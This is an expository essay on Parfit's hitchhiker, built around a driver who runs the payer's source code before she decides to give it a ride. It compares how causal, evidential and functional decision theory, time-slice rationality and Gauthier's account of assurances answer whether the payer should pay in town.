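# Whether to pay after a one-shot bargain with someone who has your source code

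## A one-shot bargain with someone who can simulate you

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. Someone receives a benefit and must then decide whether to pay for it. Nobody can force them to pay, they will never meet the helper again, and she helped only because she foresaw that they would pay. Philosophers and game theorists disagree about whether the person has any reason to pay once they have the benefit.

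The original version comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines that his car breaks down as he drives through a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver there, a stranger, a great reward if she takes him home. He can't pay now, so he promises to pay on arrival. But he is transparent, meaning that a blush or his tone of voice gives away every lie. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he won't do it. The stranger can tell, so she refuses, and he spends the night in the desert.

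Parfit argued that the traveller cannot simply decide, there and then, to keep his promise, even though deciding would get him home. The traveller knows that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can make the decision, he must believe that this will not always be true of him.

Parfit used the case to examine the Self-interest Theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Decision theorists later retold the story with higher stakes. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the traveller is dying, the price is $1,000 from a cash machine in the city, death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky's entry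 on the AI Alignment Forum, both parties are perfectly selfish and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studies tiny involuntary facial expressions. This driver also asks follow-up questions, such as whether the traveller is trying to think one thing now while expecting to think another in town.

A driver who reads the traveller's face sees the traveller's own forecast of what he will do. Academian and Heighn explain in a second entry titled *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that the traveller has a model of his future decision procedure, which he runs in the desert to find out what he will do in town. His forecast can be wrong, so a traveller who sincerely believes he will pay, but won't, gets the ride, and one who would pay but doubts himself gets left behind. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaces the face-reading driver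 with a near-perfect predictor. It helps to also specify how the predictor works.

### The running example

Suppose the traveller (from here on, the payer) is an agent that runs on a program, and the driver has the source code, the full text of the instructions that determine what the agent does. Instead of reading the payer's face, she runs a copy of the program with the input "you are now in town, the driver has brought you here, she asks for her money" and sees what it outputs. Simulation here means only running the payer's decision procedure on a described situation to see its output.

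The rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the payer. The price is $1,000. The trip costs the driver $500. Each party cares only about its own total, and being left in the desert counts as zero. Events then run in a fixed order:

1. The payer makes an apparent commitment. It promises to pay, or forms an intention, or goes through a line of reasoning that looks like a decision to pay.
2. The driver simulates the payer in town.
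3. If the copy outputs "pay", she takes the payer to town. If it outputs "refuse", she drives off.
4. In town, the payer pays or refuses.

| Payer's output for "you are now in town" | What the driver does | Payer ends with | Driver ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Rescues | $999,000 | $500 |
| Refuse | Leaves | $0 | $0 |
| Refuse | Rescues by mistake | $1,000,000 | –$500 |
| Pay | Leaves by mistake | $0 | $0 |

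If the simulation never errs, only the top two rows ever happen. The driver gains $500 on a payer and loses $500 on a refuser, so she has good reason to check before she starts the engine. (Other prices would also leave both sides better off; $1,000 is a stipulation.)

A binding commitment, such as an enforceable contract, would remove the choice at step 4 or change its payoffs. The payer in this example has only an apparent commitment. The driver wants to know the payer's disposition, which is what its decision procedure would actually output on reaching step 4. A policy is a broader rule that gives an act for every situation the agent might face. "Pay if the driver brought me here, ignore strangers who claim that she did" is a policy, and the payer's disposition in town is one part of it.

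### What "one-shot" rules out

If the payer expected to break down in the same desert next year, there would be no puzzle, because refusing would save $1,000 but might cost a rescue worth $999,000. Reputation has the same effect if other drivers hear about the refusal. Enforcement changes the payoffs at step 4, since refusing costs more than paying if a court fines defaulters $5,000. In each of these cases, paying has good effects later on, which are an ordinary reason to pay. Without these effects, paying causes nothing except the loss of $1,000.

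In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Radford Neal (2026) applies the same restriction to Newcomb's problem, which is closely related to the desert case. He requires that the chooser care only about the money from a single episode, and not about the predictor's wealth, influencing later predictions or helping other participants. He adds that this probably means nobody may take part twice.

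The problem also has to exclude conscience. Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote that his reader would keep the promise out of honesty, and then asks whether an ideally selfish agent would survive. The dollar figures stand for everything the payer cares about. Someone who would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame for not paying has a different and easier problem, because paying is clearly better for them.

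### Two theories of choice

Newcomb's problem is the standard example of a case where the two main theories of rational choice lead to different decisions. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. She has already left, and the agent may now take the opaque box or both boxes.

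Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act *a* that maximises E(V | x, a), in the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares. This is the expected value of the outcome given the agent's observations *x* and the act *a*. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes only the opaque box.

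Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The opaque box is already full or empty. Either way, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so an agent who follows CDT takes both.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* locates the disagreement between EDT and CDT in how one sets up the decision table. Under both theories, the agent should maximise expected utility, and the states in the table should be independent of the acts. In EDT, "independent" means that the act is no evidence about the state, while in CDT it means that the act has no causal influence on the state.

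Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay the driver. The CDT agent refuses because nothing it does in town can cause the rescue. The EDT agent refuses because it already knows it is in town, so paying gives it no further evidence about the ride and leaves it with $999,000 instead of $1,000,000. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box because its choice is evidence about what the box contains.

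### Which correlation does the work

There is more than one correlation in the neighbourhood, and people often run three of them together.

Among ordinary people, a promise is some evidence of payment. For a program, the promise is its output in the desert and the payment is its output in town, and nothing in the set-up makes the outputs for these two inputs agree. A few lines of code can print "I promise" at step 1 and "refuse" at step 4. This is why Parfit needed the blush to give a liar away. The driver who holds the code can ignore the promise unless the payer's program gives weight in town to a promise it remembers making. In that case the promise changes the output, so she should include that memory in the copy's input.

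The choices of two agents who reason alike are correlated. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and leaves the other with nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and cannot influence each other, but each knows that the other goes through the same considerations to the same conclusion, so they will very probably make the same choice.

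*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) distinguishes twin dilemmas from predictive dilemmas. In a twin dilemma, two agents use similar decision functions, or rules for getting from information to an act. In a predictive dilemma, such as Newcomb's problem, one agent's decision function is an input to the other's. The desert case is also predictive, with the driver as the predictor, so the driver's prediction can correlate with the payer's disposition even if the two don't think alike.

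Two variations on the example show that it depends on the link between disposition and prediction. In the first, an unmanned car replaces the driver, and a short script runs the payer's code and unlocks the doors if the output is "pay". The payer makes no promise, and the script does no reasoning of its own, so there is no likeness of minds. The payer's rescue still depends on what its program outputs for "you are now in town". In the second, the payer makes the promise and the driver has a mind just like the payer's, but she has neither the code nor any other basis for a forecast. She then has no reason to drive. She could use the likeness by asking herself what she would do in town, but that would be a way of forecasting what the payer will do.

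Yudkowsky and Soares play down the distinction. On their account, an accurate model of the agent amounts to a "twin" inside the predictor's mind, so both kinds of case involve the same kind of dependence. Even if they are right, the twin is the simulated copy, so it makes no difference what the driver herself is like.

### The puzzle

If the simulation is perfect, everyone who has met this driver in the desert and whose program pays is now in town with $999,000, while those whose programs refuse are still in the desert with nothing. If the aim is to end up with more, it seems clear that it is better to have a program that pays.

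A person who has reached town has already had her ride. She will have $999,000 if she pays the driver and $1,000,000 if she doesn't. Nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back in the desert, so refusing leaves her $1,000 better off, whatever she thinks of the driver.

Both observations are correct, and they don't contradict each other, because the first compares different people and the second compares two acts open to one person. But together they mean that an agent who picks the better act at every point does worse here than one who doesn't, which is the opposite of what most of us expect. People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem face the same embarrassment. Their defence, as David Lewis put it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, is that they never had a chance at the riches, because the predictor had reserved those for the irrational.

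If a payer in town is certain that the driver never errs, it can deduce that it will pay, so the outcome in which it keeps the extra $1,000 never occurs. Strictly, EDT then cannot assign a value to refusing, because the formula in Yudkowsky and Soares skips any act with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares give the driver a small chance of error, which keeps refusal possible without changing which group tends to do better.

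Simulation also makes it doubtful that the payer can know the ride is over. Scott Aaronson argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a predictor who could reliably foresee your choice in Newcomb's problem would need a simulation so detailed that it would be another copy of you. You might then be the copy, whose choice affects the predictor in the ordinary causal way. Neal similarly holds that near-perfect prediction requires simulating the chooser's thoughts. If consciousness depends on the processes that run and not on the material that runs them, as functionalists hold, the simulated chooser's experience would be indistinguishable from a real person's. Neal concludes that even CDT then recommends taking one box, though he grants that some might think this set-up breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem.

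The same argument applies in the desert. The copy also receives the input "you are now in town". Suppose the payer assigns probability *p* to being the copy and cares what happens to the original. If it is the copy, outputting "pay" causes a rescue worth at least $999,000. If it is the original, paying costs $1,000. Paying is better when *p* × 999,000 is greater than (1 – *p*) × 1,000, or when *p* exceeds one in a thousand.

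This tiny doubt has a large effect, but only under two premises that the bargain doesn't supply. Running the code has to produce someone who can wonder where they are, and that person has to care more about a traveller in the desert than about their own brief existence. A program that reads a sentence and prints a word may satisfy neither premise. The running example therefore sets the doubt aside, and the payer takes it as given that the ride has already happened.

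### The same problem with transparent boxes

A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes raises the same question without a driver to be grateful to. Yudkowsky and Soares credit it to Gary Drescher, who published it in 2006. The first box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. The agent walks in and sees two full boxes. Should it leave the $1,000?

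Yudkowsky and Soares call this "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. Filling the box corresponds to the rescue, seeing the full box to arriving in town, and leaving the $1,000 to paying. An agent who leaves the $1,000 gets $1,000,000, one who takes both full boxes gets $1,001,000, and one whom the predictor expected to take both finds an empty box and gets $1,000. Subtracting $1,000 from each gives the desert payoffs of $999,000, $1,000,000 and nothing.

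Yet the most common view about the boxes is that one should take both, while many people's intuition about the driver is that one should pay her. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the difference comes from the framing. One story makes dying of exposure vivid and the other a pile of visible cash, and cheating a rescuer feels like betrayal in a way that outwitting a predictor does not. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. That seems fair, but it applies as much to the intuition in favour of paying as to the one in favour of taking both boxes. Yudkowsky notes that the desert version has the practical advantage that the driver acts for understandable reasons. She has costs and wants her money, so one can sensibly ask what she would charge.

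### Three questions under one name

"Should the payer pay?" can be a question about the act, meaning what the payer should do once it is in town and has already had the ride. It can also be a question about which disposition would make the payer's life go best. Parfit answered these two questions differently and saw no inconsistency. On the Self-interest Theory as he presents it, it would be irrational for the traveller to pay, and also irrational for him to remain the kind of person who doesn't pay, if he could change. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this split. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had.

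The remaining question is which program to submit. Here someone writes the payer's code and hands it over before the driver runs it. This resembles what game theorists call a program game, where each player submits a program that can read the other's and then acts for the player. The author's choice comes before step 2 and causes the simulation's output, so an author who follows CDT will submit a program that pays, expecting $999,000 instead of nothing. If the same person were at the cash machine with the choice still open, she would follow CDT by keeping the $1,000.

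## The case against paying once the benefit has been received

People who argue against paying can accept any strength of correlation between paying and being rescued. They argue that the correlation is no use to an agent already in town. A correlation helps someone infer something they don't know from something they do, and an agent at the cash machine already knows it was rescued.

### When the evidence runs out

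Suppose the driver reads the payer's disposition correctly 99% of the time. While the payer is still in the desert and doesn't know whether she will take it, it can work out what it should expect to end up with, given each disposition it might turn out to have:

- If it is disposed to pay, 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010.
- If it is disposed to refuse, 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

For an agent still in the desert, learning that it is disposed to pay would therefore be very good news. The driver's accuracy only has to be above about 50.03% for this to hold, because the rescue is worth so much more than the price.

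Once in town, the agent knows it got the ride, so the probability of that is 1 whether it pays or refuses. Paying would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing, so an EDT agent refuses.

This is called screening off. A known fact screens off a correlation between two variables when, given that fact, one variable no longer carries information about the other. Wet umbrellas are evidence of rain, but they add no information once you have seen the rain yourself. In the same way, the payer's arrival screens off the correlation between paying and rescue.

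A payer who refuses in town still learns that the driver was wrong about it. But the payer has no financial stake in her accuracy, so this doesn't change what it should do.

As Yudkowsky notes, an EDT traveller can foresee all of this from the desert, but the foresight doesn't help. The traveller and the driver both know that the traveller will later refuse to pay, because it will see no further good news in paying.

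Screening off might even happen before the payer reaches town. Huttegger (2023) argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that decision makers can sometimes break the correlation between their acts and the state of the world by introspecting on their own beliefs and desires. If the payer already knew everything about its own leanings, it might learn nothing more about the ride from its choice, and EDT would then agree with CDT. Introspection seems unlikely to break the correlation when the driver has the source code, because she runs the whole procedure, including the introspection, and bases her prediction on its final output.

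### Why CDT refuses earlier

A CDT payer in town also refuses, but it would have refused without knowing that it had arrived.

Changing the timing shows this. Suppose the driver has run her simulation but hasn't announced the result. The payer must now decide whether to authorise a $1,000 transfer that will go through only if the payer reaches town. This is the decision she simulated. Let *q* be the payer's probability that it will get the ride. For a CDT payer, authorising the transfer is worth *q* × $999,000 and refusing is worth *q* × $1,000,000. Refusing is better by *q* × $1,000, however likely the ride is, because the decision can't affect a finished simulation.

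An EDT payer would authorise the transfer. It doesn't yet know about the ride, so its choice is still evidence, and the relevant figures are the $989,010 and $10,000 given earlier.

CDT and EDT agents therefore stop wanting to pay at different moments. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe these moments as the loss of causal control and the loss of evidential control. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent loses causal control when the predictor observes it. If the boxes are transparent, an EDT agent loses evidential control when it sees what is inside. Before the relevant moment, each agent would spend money to bind its later self, and afterwards each would take the extra $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer list Parfit's hitchhiker among the cases in which EDT agents change their minds this way, and they add that it would be hypocritical for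 an evidentialist to criticize CDT for the same kind of change.

### Two evidential theories and one causal theory

So far, the payer has been evaluating a single act. EDT might do better if the payer evaluated its whole plan, from the desert to the cash machine. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) extended EDT and CDT to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. In their model, the world contains a hidden state, which includes facts about the agent that the agent cannot see. The driver's prediction is one such fact.

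They found two natural ways to extend EDT, which differ in what the agent treats as evidence about its next observation:

- In the action-evidential version, the agent uses its history and its next act.
- In the policy-evidential version, the agent also uses all the later acts that its policy prescribes. Everitt and colleagues gloss this as "the kind of agent I am".

CDT has only one natural extension. A CDT agent works out the effects of an act as if it had been set from outside, which cuts the link between the act and its usual causes. An act set this way is no evidence about the hidden state, so adding all the agent's future acts, also set from outside, does not change its forecast of what it will observe next.

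Everitt and colleagues tested the theories on several problems. The closest to the rescue is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty. An action-evidential agent values the plan "look, then take only the opaque box" at $500,000, because the act of looking is no evidence about what is inside. A policy-evidential agent values it at $990,000, because it also counts the later act of taking one box as evidence. The plan "look, then take both" is worth $501,000 to the action-evidential agent and $11,000 to the policy-evidential agent.

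After looking and finding the million, however, both kinds of EDT agent compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. Everitt and colleagues accept a plan only if the agent would still choose each step on reaching it, so a policy-evidential agent has to discard "look, then take only the opaque box" despite its high value. Oddly, both kinds of agent then decline to look in the box, even though looking is free, because they know they would take both boxes if they did.

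A traveller can't use the same trick, because it will notice that it is in town. Suppose the payer starts out thinking that it is as likely as not to get a ride, and that it would pay in 99% of the cases where it got one. If the driver leaves it behind, it has nothing to decide. The method of Everitt and colleagues then gives these values:

| Theory | Plan to pay, valued in the desert | Plan to refuse, valued in the desert | Paying, valued in town | Refusing, valued in town |
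|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $499,500 | $500,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Policy-evidential | about $497,000 | about $9,900 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Causal | $499,500 | $500,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |

(The policy-evidential value of the plan to pay is lower than $989,010 because this method counts only acts that the agent gets to perform. A traveller left in the desert never reaches the cash machine, so being left there is compatible with either plan.)

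A policy-evidential payer in the desert very much wants to be the kind of agent that pays, but in town it refuses for the same reason as the other two. Treating one's whole policy as evidence isn't enough if the payer re-evaluates that policy after each observation. By the time it has to pay, it already knows it was rescued, so its policy no longer gives it evidence about whether it will be.

### Separate deciders

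According to time-slice rationality, a view that the philosopher Brian Hedden developed, an agent who wants in the desert to be someone who pays, and then refuses in town, has done nothing wrong as a reasoner. A time-slice is a person at a moment. On this view, the traveller in the desert and the traveller in town are separate deciders with different evidence, and each answers only for its own decision.

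Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, begins by asking what a person's options are. A hiker comes to a swollen creek that he is able to ford, but he seriously doubts that he can. It would be strange to call him irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that a person can be rationally required to do only what they can do and believe is fully under their control, and that only the decisions they can make right now meet this condition.

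An agent's options at a given time do not include sequences of acts. In the desert, the traveller can decide to accept the ride and then pay, and that decision may be rational. But the traveller cannot carry out the whole sequence there, because the later self in town will decide whether to pay. If the later self reconsiders and refuses, each decision may have been rational when it was made.

Hedden illustrates the point with a case of Parfit's, in which a young Russian nobleman expects to inherit $100,000 at sixty. He is a fervent leftist but knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by then. He signs away $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at sixty he gives $50,000 to right-wing ones. The gifts cancel out, and at both ages he would have preferred to make neither. Hedden compares the two selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. When two prisoners each do what is better for themselves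 and end up worse off, we don't usually call the pair irrational, and Hedden thinks we should treat the two selves the same way.

Hedden makes an exception for people who can bind themselves. If the nobleman knows that he can bind himself now to making the gift later, he would be irrational not to. The exception doesn't apply to the traveller in the running example, whose commitment is only apparent.

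Hedden's later paper *Time-Slice Rationality* defends a similar view about belief. On this view, the attitudes you ought to have now don't depend directly on the attitudes you have at other times, and your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes play the same role as your beliefs about other people's. One of his arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates perfect duplicates of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. We can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence alone, without first settling whether either is the original woman. If personal identity makes no difference to what you should believe, your past attitudes have no special authority.

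DiGiovanni applies the idea to the transparent boxes and to the hitchhiker. He holds that rationality may well be about "winning", but always from the point of view of whoever is deciding. The earlier self wins if the predictor expects the later self to leave the $1,000, but the later self can see the million and wins nothing by leaving the $1,000. The earlier self's intention to leave it doesn't bind the later self, and DiGiovanni holds that it creates no rational obligation either, just as my endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige you to follow it.

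DiGiovanni also answers a question from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, Carlsmith would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm if he didn't pay, and he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and simply pay. In DiGiovanni's analogy, your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in town with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that your mother burn $5. Your mother is very glad that you are alive, but she has no reason to burn the money.

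The analogy illustrates well how little reason the past rescue gives a new decider to pay, but it leaves out the prediction. Suppose the driver had first simulated your mother, and had rescued you only because she foresaw that your mother would burn the $5. DiGiovanni's argument would still apply, since your mother can't undo the rescue. But anyone who felt that the traveller should pay will probably also feel that your mother should burn the $5, so the analogy is unlikely to persuade people who didn't already agree with DiGiovanni.

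Treating the two selves as separate people also creates a problem. The philosopher Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, points out that players who care only about the same total can't end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each takes what is better for themselves and all of them lose. He was discussing another puzzle about prediction, but his point also applies to the rescue. Unlike the nobleman's two selves, who want different things, the traveller's two selves both want the traveller to end up with as much as possible. The traveller loses the ride because the driver looks ahead to what the later self will do with its better information, not because the two selves have conflicting aims.

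Others doubt that rationality can do without norms that span time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) defends at least one such norm, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. That norm would count somewhat against Hedden's view, but it wouldn't require paying the driver. The plan "Pay her $1,000 in town" has no missing details, and the payer in town is deciding whether to carry it out.

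### "Why aren't you rich?"

The obvious objection is that people who would refuse to pay die in the desert, however carefully they reason. Philosophers usually raise a similar objection against people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, asking why they aren't rich if they're so rational. In the rescue, the objection applies to EDT agents too, since they also refuse to pay.

Everitt and colleagues agree with the objection. They write that what counts in the end is "whether you win", and that you should make crazy decisions if winning involves them. But they show that this standard doesn't always favour EDT. In their toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone offers you a kitten to pet. Petting it is pleasant and can't infect you, but it is evidence that you already have the parasite. An EDT agent declines and gives up the pleasure for nothing. They conclude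 that neither theory is the final answer.

The standard reply to the objection has the same form as Lewis's defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The driver rewards the disposition to pay rather than the act of paying, so the stranded refusers never had the payers' opportunities. The philosopher James Joyce made a similar reply about Newcomb's problem in 1999. As Oesterheld and Conitzer summarise it, the CDT agent, unlike the EDT agent, makes the best of its situation given what is in the box.

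Ending up poorer isn't always a sign of irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that for any decision theory, you can invent a problem that rewards people simply for using a different one. If an eccentric gives $1,000,000 to everyone who follows EDT, CDT agents will end up poorer, but that isn't evidence about which theory is right.

Unlike the eccentric, the driver doesn't care which theory the payer follows or why it pays. She checks only whether it will pay, so a CDT agent with a bug that made it pay would also get the ride. The reply therefore has to depend on the difference between *being disposed* to pay, which earned the ride, and *paying*, which now earns nothing. These are hard to separate in a program that always gives the same output on the same input, because if it refuses in town, it never had the disposition. Someone who thinks paying is irrational can accept this and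 still hold, as Parfit did, that the lucky traveller is better off for having a disposition that will make it throw away $1,000. One of the main disagreements about the case is whether this position is stable.

### The box seller

Oesterheld and Conitzer thought the objection would be more convincing with a case in which CDT agents voluntarily lose money. A traveller stranded in the desert can say that nobody offered them a ride, but someone who could have kept their money by declining the deal has no such excuse.

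In one example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not choose. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

Any box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing $3, because the seller's prediction is wrong 25% of the time. The box is therefore worth 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average. The buyer pays $1 for it, so the seller gains an average of $0.25 per sale. An EDT agent buys nothing because it expects to lose money on either box.

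A CDT agent buys a box. It can't affect what is in the boxes, so it uses the probabilities it had before considering its own choice. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted box 1 and box 2, and *p*₀ its probability that she predicted no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she predicted box 1, so the probability that it does is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. That box seems to be worth at least $1.50, so the agent expects a profit of at least $0.50 from buying it. Once it has paid, it can treat its purchase as evidence, and it now thinks the box is probably empty.

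Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The CDT agent knows it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays. It could have kept all its money by turning her down on both days.

The seller hardly needs any skill at prediction, so causal theorists gain little by replying that nobody could predict them well enough. Suppose she is right 51% of the time and puts in $2.02 instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least a cent, but the seller gains about a cent per sale on average. A buyer could do better by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict, but CDT never strictly favours doing so, and the seller could empty the boxes whenever she saw the buyer toss one. If the buyer is a deterministic program and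 the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly and every box she sells will be empty.

Schwarz, himself a causal theorist, says he can't see any appeal in the idea that buying a box is right. He thinks Oesterheld and Conitzer are criticising the wrong version of CDT. On the version he prefers, an option has to be best by the beliefs you have when you choose, not those you had before deliberating. Once you lean towards box 1, you should think it is probably empty, so you can't rationally choose it. You can't rationally choose to buy nothing either, since that would be evidence that both boxes are full, so you should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how your indecision will end, you make a profit on average and do better than an EDT agent.

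This reply works well for a buyer whose indecision is unpredictable, but not for one whose source code the seller can run, because she can also see how the indecision ends. Schwarz accepts that no choice is stable in that case. He suggests that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, or that the norms of rationality may not determine what the buyer should do.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe another option, a version of CDT in which the buyer considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the one that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty under one distribution and box 2 is probably empty under another, so the buyer buys neither. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 under every distribution.

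That agent would also refuse to pay the driver. Refusing is better by $1,000 whatever the driver predicted, but neither of the seller's boxes is better whatever the seller predicted. So the box seller is a serious problem for CDT in its usual form but only a weak argument for paying in town. EDT agents never buy a box, and they also refuse to pay the driver. The timing also differs, a point Oesterheld and Conitzer stress about Newcomb's problem. Between the desert and the cash machine, the driver runs her simulation and the payer learns that it has the ride, so its earlier and later selves have some reason to judge paying differently. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in the box seller's case.

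## The case for paying because you have bound yourself

Many people who would refuse to pay once in town would still, in the desert, bind themselves to pay. Hedden thinks it is irrational not to bind yourself if you can, and DiGiovanni agrees that the earlier self ought to. Carlsmith (2021) writes in *Can you control the past?* that everyone accepts this much. People disagree about which steps bind the payer, and about whether being bound gives the payer a reason to pay or only means that they will.

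### What counts as binding

In *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow*, Ferrero (2006) imagines a philosopher who decides today to spill ink during tomorrow's lecture. She could take a pill that will make her arm jerk and knock over the inkpot, but then she won't really be acting when the ink spills. She could hire someone to kill her if she doesn't spill it, which leaves her a choice but changes the payoffs. Or she could simply decide today, and spill the ink tomorrow because she still finds it worth doing.

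The payer has similar options, and because it is a program, it may also be able to rewrite itself.

| Step taken in the desert | Paying in town | Refusing in town | Output of the driver's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an automatic transfer of $1,000 | $999,000 | Impossible | Nothing left to decide |
| Post a $5,000 bond, lost on refusal | $999,000 | $995,000 | Pay |
| Rewrite the code so that it pays | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Pay |
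| Resolve to pay | $999,000 | $1,000,000 | Depends on what the code does with the resolution |

The transfer and the bond would convince a driver who knew nothing about the payer's code. She would only have to check the bank's paperwork and assume that the payer prefers more money to less.

Rewriting the code doesn't change the payoffs. Refusing would still be worth $1,000 more, but the program no longer acts on that comparison. An ordinary stranger couldn't see such a change, so the payer would need a bond to convince her. The driver with the source code runs the new program, gets the output "pay" and gives the ride. Her access therefore replaces a court or a bond, at no cost to the payer. The change has to come before she runs the code, and it has to last. If the program would restore its old code on reaching town, the copy she runs will do the same and output "refuse".

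A resolution, like a promise, matters only if the program still gives it weight in town. A program that only compares dollar amounts will refuse to pay, whatever it resolved in the desert, while one that carries out its earlier resolutions will pay. The driver can tell them apart by reading the code, but that doesn't make the resolution any stronger.

The effect of a resolution on a person is less clear. Ferrero recalls Sartre's gambler, who has sincerely resolved never to gamble again. Back at the table, he realises that his resolution is now only a memory and that nothing prevents him from playing. Ferrero stresses that the gambler isn't weak-willed. Anyone who can bind himself by an act of will can apparently unbind himself by another.

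Ferrero answers that genuine decisions rely on our reasons staying the same over time. We can trust yesterday's deliberation because the considerations behind it still hold today. That works for the ink example, but it doesn't help the payer much, because the payer decided to pay in order to get a ride and has already had it.

### Gauthier's test

David Gauthier tried to show that the payer still has a reason to pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defended constrained maximization, a disposition to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who will keep them, even when one could gain more by breaking them. He assumed that people are "translucent", so that others can often see what they are disposed to do. People will then exclude from their agreements anyone disposed to break them for gain, and constrained maximizers will do better. Gauthier concluded that agents should choose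 the dispositions that benefit them most, and that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition.

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) revised this view using a case adapted from Hume. Two farmers would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first, so he needs his neighbour's help now and would have to return it in a fortnight. He doesn't care about her, and he is moving to Florida after the harvest, so his reputation doesn't matter. If he judges every act by its consequences from then on, he knows he won't return the help. He can't sincerely assure her that he will, so he harvests alone.

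Gauthier thinks this farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. But a rule of keeping every assurance would be too strict, since someone might promise to meet a friend "come what may" and then remember an important interview. A rule of keeping only the assurances that were rational to give would be too lax. If you offered $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50, you could take it and then refuse to pay on the grounds that your offer was a mistake. Nobody who knew you followed this rule would sell you anything.

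Gauthier settled on a comparison between two outcomes:

1. How well you expect your life to go if you keep the assurance.
2. How well you would have expected it to go if you had never given any assurance.

You should keep the assurance if doing so is at least as good. If it is worse, the assurance has turned out to be foolish, and you should do whatever is best for you now.

In the rescue, the payer has $999,000 if it keeps its assurance, and would have been left in the desert with nothing if it had never given one. It should therefore pay, and pay the full $1,000 even if it learns that the driver would have accepted $600, because $999,000 is still much better than nothing.

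The comparison leaves out the $1,000,000 from refusing. Gauthier's reason is that nobody can choose, as a single plan, to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because giving it sincerely involves intending to keep it. Source-code access makes the omission more natural, since no program ends up with the $1,000,000 if the simulation never errs.

### Why the test rejects failed threats

The same argument doesn't support carrying out threats. Suppose that instead of offering money, the payer threatens to slash the driver's tyres unless she takes it to town for free. Slashing them would ruin the payer's $50 knife. If she refuses and the payer carries out the threat, it loses $50, whereas it would have lost nothing if it had never made the threat. The payer should therefore leave the tyres alone. A driver with the payer's source code can run the program on the input "the driver has refused",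 see that it does nothing, and ignore the threat.

An agent has to keep an assurance only when it has worked, but has to carry out a threat only when it has failed. Gauthier had previously defended carrying out failed threats if making them had been a good bet. He gave this up because an agent whose threat fails learns that its plan didn't make its life go better. The payer who arrives in town learns no such thing, because the assurance worked as the payer hoped.

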